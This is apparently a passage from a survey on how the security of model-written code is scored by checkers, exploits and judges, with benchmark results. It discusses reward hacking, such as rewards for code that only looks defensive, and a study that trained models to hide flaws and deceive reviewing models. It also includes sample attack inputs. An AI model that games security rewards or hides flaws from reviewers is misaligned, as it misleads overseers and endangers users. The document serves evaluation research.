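SRCode is designed to show the model being trained which part of a program was secure. A larger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, marks the tokens that implement a defence, such as a check on an array index, and each marked token receives an extra reward of 0.2. If the larger model finds a vulnerability anywhere in the program, SRCode spreads a penalty evenly over all the tokens. A separate reward model also contributes to the score.

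This could encourage code that merely looks defensive. The researchers cap the negative reward at 0.2. If that cap applies to the whole program, one marked token is enough to cancel the penalty for a vulnerability. Reading the programs that the larger model approved would show whether this happened.

Quan and colleagues report results for several ways of training Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and for a 14-billion-parameter PurpCode model. Both columns cover C and C++ tasks.

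| Training | CWEval: secure and working | CodeLMSec: no CodeQL alert |
|---|---|---|
| No security training | 28.9% | 75.9% |
| SafeCoder's data | 19.2% | 87.2% |
| Reinforcement learning without token rewards | 26.9% | 84.5% |
| SRCode | 38.5% | 88.7% |
| PurpCode (14B) | 25.0% | 89.2% |

Reinforcement learning without token rewards raised the CodeQL score by 8.6 points and lowered the share of secure, working programs by 2.0 points. Training on SafeCoder's data raised the first and lowered the second by larger amounts. An evaluator who relied on CodeLMSec alone would have counted both as clear successes.

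PurpCode has the best CodeQL score but one of the lowest CWEval scores. This does not show that its training caused the low CWEval score, because it trained mainly on Python and there is no result for its untrained 14-billion-parameter base model. On CWEval's Python tasks, it scored 52.0%, compared with 45.0% for the untrained 7-billion-parameter model and 54.2% for SRCode.

Quan and colleagues suggest that CodeLMSec's loosely worded prompts let models score well by writing cautious code. They warn that a small gain caused by similarity between training and evaluation does not imply better security in real use. That warning also applies to their own CodeLMSec result, since CodeQL helped check the training repairs and is also used to score CodeLMSec. The 9.6-point gain on CWEval is stronger evidence for SRCode because CWEval is not scored with CodeQL.

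### When a checker is a useful reward

A checker can still be a good source of rewards if something else scores the result. The same version with the same rules gives the same verdict on the same program, and it does not need new security tests for each task. Each alert also identifies a line and a problem, which gives a model more information than a failed test.

Checking time depends on the tool. Wu and colleagues found checkers too slow for their purpose, but Liu and colleagues analysed thousands of programs in less than a minute by sending them to CodeGuru in batches, which avoids restarting the tool for each program. Checker guidance can use fewer tokens than self-criticism. On RiskyPy with DeepSeek, Steering used 1.7 times as many output tokens as unguided generation, while Self-Refine used 18.3 times as many for a similar gain.

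Alerts are most useful when the repair is small and local. A model can fix the XML parser problem that Semgrep flags by replacing one library with another. After this alert, DeepSeek solved 30 of 99 cases and broke two. Removing a call to `eval`, which runs text as code, often means restructuring the program. DeepSeek solved 21 of 33 such cases without breaking any, but Qwen2.5-72B solved 2 of 63 and broke 23. Based on these results, a rule that is a good training signal for one model could mostly teach another to write broken programs.

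Lunghi and colleagues recommend using only rules with clear local fixes and filtering out alerts that conflict with the task. A training reward would also need functional tests for the same programs, so that the model is not rewarded for breaking the code or dropping a feature. Experimenters could leave some of the checker's rules out of the reward and see whether alerts from those rules also fall. If they do, training may have affected more than the rewarded rules, but the programs would still need an independent security test, because code that the checker cannot analyse lowers every rule's count.

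## Scoring security by running the code

An execution oracle runs a program with ordinary inputs to test whether it does its task, then with an attacker's inputs to test whether the attack works. The verdict depends on what the program does, so the oracle doesn't need a separate rule for each way of writing a flaw.

### One task, tested twice

One task in *BaxBench* (2025) is to write a web application that works as a calculator. A visitor sends a line of arithmetic to the address `/compute`, and the application returns the answer. Suppose a model writes it in Python and passes the visitor's text to `eval`, which runs text as code. The test has four steps:

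1. Start the application.
2. Send `3 + 4 - 2`. The application returns 5, so it passes this functional test.
3. Send `10**10**10`, a number with about ten billion digits. A secure application rejects the request. This one tries to calculate the number and can exhaust the server's resources (CWE-400).
4. Send an instruction to print the marker `PWND`. If the marker comes back, the server has run the visitor's text as code, which is code injection (CWE-94).

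The application works but fails both security tests. Replacing `eval` with a parser that accepts only arithmetic would stop the attack in step 4, but not the one in step 3, because `10**10**10` is valid arithmetic. To stop that attack, the program would also have to limit the size of its calculations.

Now suppose the program checks that the text contains only digits and arithmetic operators before it calls `eval`. A checker that flags every call to `eval` would still raise an alert, but the code-injection attack would fail.

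### Three benchmarks

*CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tests single functions. *SeCodePLT* (2024) also tests functions, some from real projects, while BaxBench tests whole web backends.

| Benchmark | Size | Languages | CWE entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWEval | 119 tasks | C, C++, Go, JavaScript, Python | 31 |
| BaxBench | 392 tasks | Six | 13 |
| SeCodePLT | About 5,900 samples | Python, C, C++, Java | 44 |

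CWEval's prompts never mention security. For each task, Peng and colleagues wrote a secure solution that passes every test and at least one insecure solution that passes the functional tests but fails a security test. Together, these solutions show that the flaw is real, that the tests can detect it and that a programmer can avoid it without losing the feature.

The CWEval security tests check more than a function's return value. A time limit catches inputs that make a program run almost forever. For out-of-bounds memory access in C, CWEval compiles the program with AddressSanitizer, which reports invalid memory access while the program runs. For SQL injection, the test checks what happened to the data.

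BaxBench combines 28 scenarios, such as the calculator, with 14 web frameworks. Security experts designed the exploits for each scenario. The exploits attack the application through its web address, so the same exploit can test a Python application and its equivalents in other languages.

SeCodePLT starts from about 1,600 hand-checked examples, each with a vulnerable program, a repaired version and tests for function and security. The researchers wrote the Python examples. For C and C++, they used past vulnerabilities in real projects and the inputs that triggered them. For Java, they adapted an existing test suite. Language models then reworded the tasks and changed the code, and the researchers ran both versions of each new example to confirm that only the repaired one passed the security tests.

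Those changes rename variables and functions or reorder interchangeable instructions. They do not change the form of the flaw, so thousands of samples do not contain thousands of different surface forms of it.

#### SafeCoder under execution

Peng and colleagues ran CWEval on SafeCoder's released version of CodeLlama-7B, and the result differed greatly from the 25-point average gain that CodeQL had measured on the vulnerability classes covered in training.

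| | Original CodeLlama-7B | With SafeCoder |
|---|---|---|
| Working programs | 30.8% | 15.4% |
| Secure and working programs | 13.8% | 7.4% |
| Secure share of working programs | 45% | 48% |

SafeCoder halved the share of programs that worked and barely changed how often a working program was secure. Peng and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to avoid writing security-sensitive code. However, they compared SafeCoder with the original model, whereas He and colleagues compared it with ordinary instruction tuning, so some of the lost functionality could come from the instruction tuning that SafeCoder also includes. SVEN and SafeCoder also scored low when Tessa and colleagues tested security and function together.

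### Results for current models

In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) ran CWEval on 32 models from seven developers, with 100 programs per task. The models include GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and recent open-weight models, but not Claude, which an earlier study had covered.

The main measure is the share of all programs that work but are insecure. Among the developers' newest flagship models, it ranged from 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 2024 it was about 31% for both GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, so Google's models seem to have improved very little.

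That impression is partly due to the measure. From Gemini 1.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share of programs that worked rose from 69% to 94%, and the share of working programs that were insecure fell from 45% to 30%. The share of all programs that were both secure and functional rose from 38% to about 66%. The newer model is much safer to use, but it also completes many tasks that the older one failed, and some of those new solutions are insecure.

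The results vary widely by vulnerability class:

| Class | Working programs from the newest models |
|---|---|
| Log injection (CWE-117) | Nearly all insecure for every developer |
| HTTP response splitting (CWE-113) | Nearly all insecure, except for OpenAI's models |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | None insecure for GPT-5.6 Sol, all insecure for Qwen 3.5 |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | At least half insecure, except for GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro |
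| XPath injection (CWE-643) | Solved by OpenAI's models, mostly insecure for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Deserialisation of untrusted data (CWE-502) | Nearly all insecure for DeepSeek's models |

Log injection occurs when a line break in a visitor's text creates a false entry in a log. HTTP response splitting similarly uses line breaks to control the headers a server sends to a browser. Removing the line breaks is a simple repair for both. GPT-5 made this repair in more than half of its working programs for response splitting, but the newest OpenAI models lost part of that gain.

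DeepSeek's flagship model improved strongly on cross-site scripting and path traversal but still wrote mostly insecure XPath queries. This shows that a model can improve on some injection flaws and remain poor on a closely related one, though it is not a test of security training.

Newer models also introduced flaws that older ones had avoided. In one group of tasks, a program searches text for a pattern the caller supplies. Earlier flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek used a plain text search, while the newest ones treat the pattern as a regular expression, a small language for describing text. An attacker who controls both the pattern and the text can make that search use excessive resources.

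Santos de Moura and colleagues warn that several CWE entries are tested by only one or two tasks, so the results apply to those particular tasks more than to whole classes. CWEval is also older than most of the models, so its tasks may have been in their training data. That could exaggerate the improvements but would not explain the remaining flaws.

#### Differences between languages

The same class could be easy in one language and hard in another. For tasks that require verifying a cryptographic signature (CWE-347), 73% of working Go programs were insecure, compared with 4% in Python. The insecure programs check the signature but accept any algorithm from the same family. Python's library does not decode a token unless the programmer names an algorithm, so nearly every Python program names one.

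Deserialisation showed the opposite pattern. About 80% of working Python programs were insecure and none of the JavaScript ones were, because the JavaScript library is safe by default. Using the same kind of oracle in both languages removes differences between checkers, but a test of transfer to a new language must still separate what the model learned from what the library does automatically.

#### Larger tasks

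Models do worse when they have to add a feature to an existing project. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on SusVibes, which has 186 such tasks in Python. Averaged over three agent programs, DeepSeek V4 Pro passed the functional criteria on 82% of tasks and the security criteria on 21%. GPT-5.4 reached 69% and 20%.

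There seems to be no comparable set of 2026 results for the leading models on BaxBench or SeCodePLT. The closest is from Lunghi and colleagues, who tested DeepSeek-V4.1-flash on BaxBench, but only in Python.

### Why execution suits a held-out form test

Peng and colleagues use a CodeQL rule for incomplete checks on web addresses to illustrate the problem with checkers. The rule looks for insecure checks made with Python's `in`, `startswith` or `endswith`. It catches two vulnerable programs but misses two others that differ only slightly, and it also flags a secure one. An exploit that supplies a hostile address can test all of these programs without a rule for each string operation.

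If an exploit detects the same share of flaws whether the code uses concatenation, f-strings or joined lists, its overall recall stays constant even if training changes how often the model uses each form. This holds even if the exploit misses some flaws.

That equality still needs checking, because CWEval's insecure solutions confirm only that the tests work on at least one insecure version of each task, and that version may use only one form. Before running a held-out form test, the experimenter should therefore try the attacks on the hand-written programs in every form.

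The CWEval results also support using half-finished files to steer a model towards a particular form of code. The Python deserialisation prompts import an unsafe YAML loader, and most of the programs the researchers inspected use it. In tasks that unpack an archive, C and C++ programs copy the prompt's example, which does not check file paths. The Go prompts have no such example, and most Go programs check the paths.

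Two of the better results on new vulnerability classes already come from running tests on the generated code. Wang and colleagues found transfer between injection and memory safety, and *SecureVibe* gained 7.1 points on BaxBench and 11.5 on SusVibes for CWE entries absent from its training.

### A static check compared with exploits

A static check can agree closely with exploits under favourable conditions. Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Pressure*, trained one group of language models to hide flaws in changes to real applications and another group to find them. A comparison of static and executed verdicts on 600 code changes gave these counts:

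| | Exploit worked | No working exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Static check raised an alert | 390 | 35 |
| No alert | 19 | 156 |

The exploits worked on 409 changes, and the static check flagged 390 of them, a recall of 95.4%. If every alert without a working exploit was false, 390 of the check's 425 alerts were correct, a precision of 91.8%.

This recall is far higher than on open tasks, where a model can write any program that meets a request. In Firouzi and Ghafari's data, recall was 34% for CodeQL and 54% for Semgrep. Santos de Moura and colleagues describe an older comparison on code from GitHub Copilot, in which CodeQL found the targeted flaw in 18.5% of programs and manual inspection found it in 73.8%. Even if every flaw CodeQL reported was real, its recall was only 25%.

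The experimental design used by Pahwa and colleagues probably explains much of the difference. They planted known classes of flaw in the applications and kept a site only if an existing exploit worked there. Each successful exploit ran from a part of the application that outsiders can reach to the edited operation. A taint check needs such a path, which isolated functions often lack. Their check was also differential, meaning it compared the code before and after a change, which is easier than searching a whole program for any possible flaw.

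The static check's result also did not affect the reward of the models that wrote the flaws, so training gave them no incentive to evade it. They were rewarded for deceiving the reviewing models.

The calculation also leaves out flaws that neither method found. If a tenth of the 156 changes in the last cell contained such a flaw, the check's recall would be about 92%. Some of the 35 alerts without a working exploit could point to real flaws that the exploit failed to trigger.

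High recall alone would not make this check an accurate measure of improvement. It flagged 35 of the 191 changes without a working exploit, a false-alarm rate of 18%. If training halved the true insecure rate from 40% to 20%, and the check's false-alarm and miss rates stayed the same, the share of changes flagged would fall by only 31%.

### What an exploit can miss

A successful exploit proves that a program is insecure, but a failed one shows only that this attack did not work. The share of working programs that withstand the exploits is therefore an upper bound on the share that are secure, provided the tests raise no false alarms.

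Which flaws an exploit misses depends on its inputs and on the program's defences. In the customer lookup example, a model might still build the query by concatenation but first delete the word `OR` from the visitor's text. The attack `x' OR 'a'='a` would then fail, but an attacker could still end the name with a quotation mark and add a different SQL command, such as `UNION`. If security training taught a model to write filters like this, the exploit's recall would fall and the measured improvement would be too large. Experimenters can reduce this risk by using several attacks for each flaw and keeping some of them out of any training reward.

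Attacks also have to reach the vulnerable part of the program. A test that sends hostile text only as a customer's name will not find an injection vulnerability in the setting that controls the sort order. The C and C++ tests in SeCodePLT have a similar limit because they reuse the input that triggered the original vulnerability. A model could rewrite the function with a different memory error that this input does not reach.

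Some flaws produce no visible failure when the program runs. A program that generates passwords from a predictable random-number generator returns output that looks normal. SeCodePLT uses a static rule for this class (CWE-338). Finding an unsalted password hash requires access to the stored data. Flaws that depend on the exact timing of two requests may appear in one run but not the next.

Missing authorisation is often easier to test for by running the code than by using a checker, as long as the task specifies who may see what. The test can log in as one customer and request another's records, without having to locate the code that should prevent this.

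A program that doesn't start can't be attacked, so experimenters should count it as a failure to do the task, not as a secure program. The same applies to the BaxBench applications that became unreachable when models followed a Semgrep alert. The test can also be uninformative when models are weak. Wang and colleagues had to train their models on BaxBench's format first, because the original models produced too few working applications to measure security.

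The functional tests can also be wrong. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) found that test suites used to train and evaluate coding models sometimes accept incorrect patches.

Executed tests can also raise false alarms. A secure program may fail a test because it exceeds the time limit on a slow computer, and an attack script may itself cause the damage it is supposed to detect. Le and colleagues had language models write attack scripts, and automatic checks rejected 11% of the scripts, for example because a script replaced the function under test or performed the dangerous operation itself.

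### Comparing the oracles

Le and colleagues compared four sources of feedback. GPT-5.4-mini wrote a solution to each CWEval task and revised it over five rounds, using one kind of feedback throughout. The researchers scored the result with CWEval's own tests, which they kept hidden from the model.

| Feedback | Change in the share that the feedback source called secure | Change in the secure-and-functional rate on hidden tests |
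|---|---|---|
| Attacks, with a verdict based on the recorded behaviour | +33.3 points | +25.2 points |
| CodeQL | +5.0 | +6.7 |
| A language model reading the source code | +16.0 | 0.0 |
| Tests and expected results written by a language model | +11.8 | −1.7 |

The last two methods showed clear progress that the hidden tests did not confirm. The tests written by a language model ran the code but were still unreliable, because the model had to predict the correct result of each attack. When it predicted wrongly, a test could reject a secure program or accept an insecure one.

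The most successful method separated writing the attack from judging the result. One model wrote the attack without stating what should happen. The system then ran the program and recorded its outputs, errors and effects, such as any commands it executed. It judged the clear cases with fixed rules and the rest with a language model. In a separate comparison, GPT-5.2 was right 88% of the time when judging such records and 61% of the time when judging source code. Reading source code also used more output tokens and cost more.

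The comparison is biased towards the first method, because the hidden tests also attack running programs and probably miss some of the same flaws. With 119 tasks, CodeQL's gain of 6.7 points is eight tasks, while the gain of 25.2 points is 30 tasks, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

The oracles also differ in what they cost and which flaws they can find:

| Oracle | Cost | Coverage | Typical error |
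|---|---|---|---|
| Checker | Low for each program, with no new tests for each task | Classes and forms that its rules describe, even in programs that do not run | Misses unfamiliar forms and missing checks, and flags harmless code |
| Exploit | High for each new task, then low for each program | Any form that its inputs can trigger in a working program | Misses flaws that need a different input |
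| Human review | High for every program | Any class, including missing checks | Overlooks flaws, and reviewers disagree about what counts as one |
| Model judge reading source code | Moderate for every program | Any class or language in principle | Misjudges what the code does, and some judges flag nearly everything |
| Model judge reading a record of execution | Moderate, plus the cost of attacking and running the program | Behaviour that the attacks expose | Misses whatever the attacks did not trigger |

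When a vulnerability class can be triggered by running the code, exploits are the best main oracle for a held-out form test, because their coverage depends least on how the model writes the flaw. Human reviewers can then read a random sample of the working programs that no exploit broke to estimate what the exploits miss.

A checker can help direct further review. If it flags a program that survived the attacks, either the alert is false or the attacks missed a vulnerability. When a reviewer confirms a missed vulnerability, the experimenter can add an attack that covers it and run that attack on the programs the model wrote both before and after training. Running it on only one group would change the oracle's recall between the two measurements.
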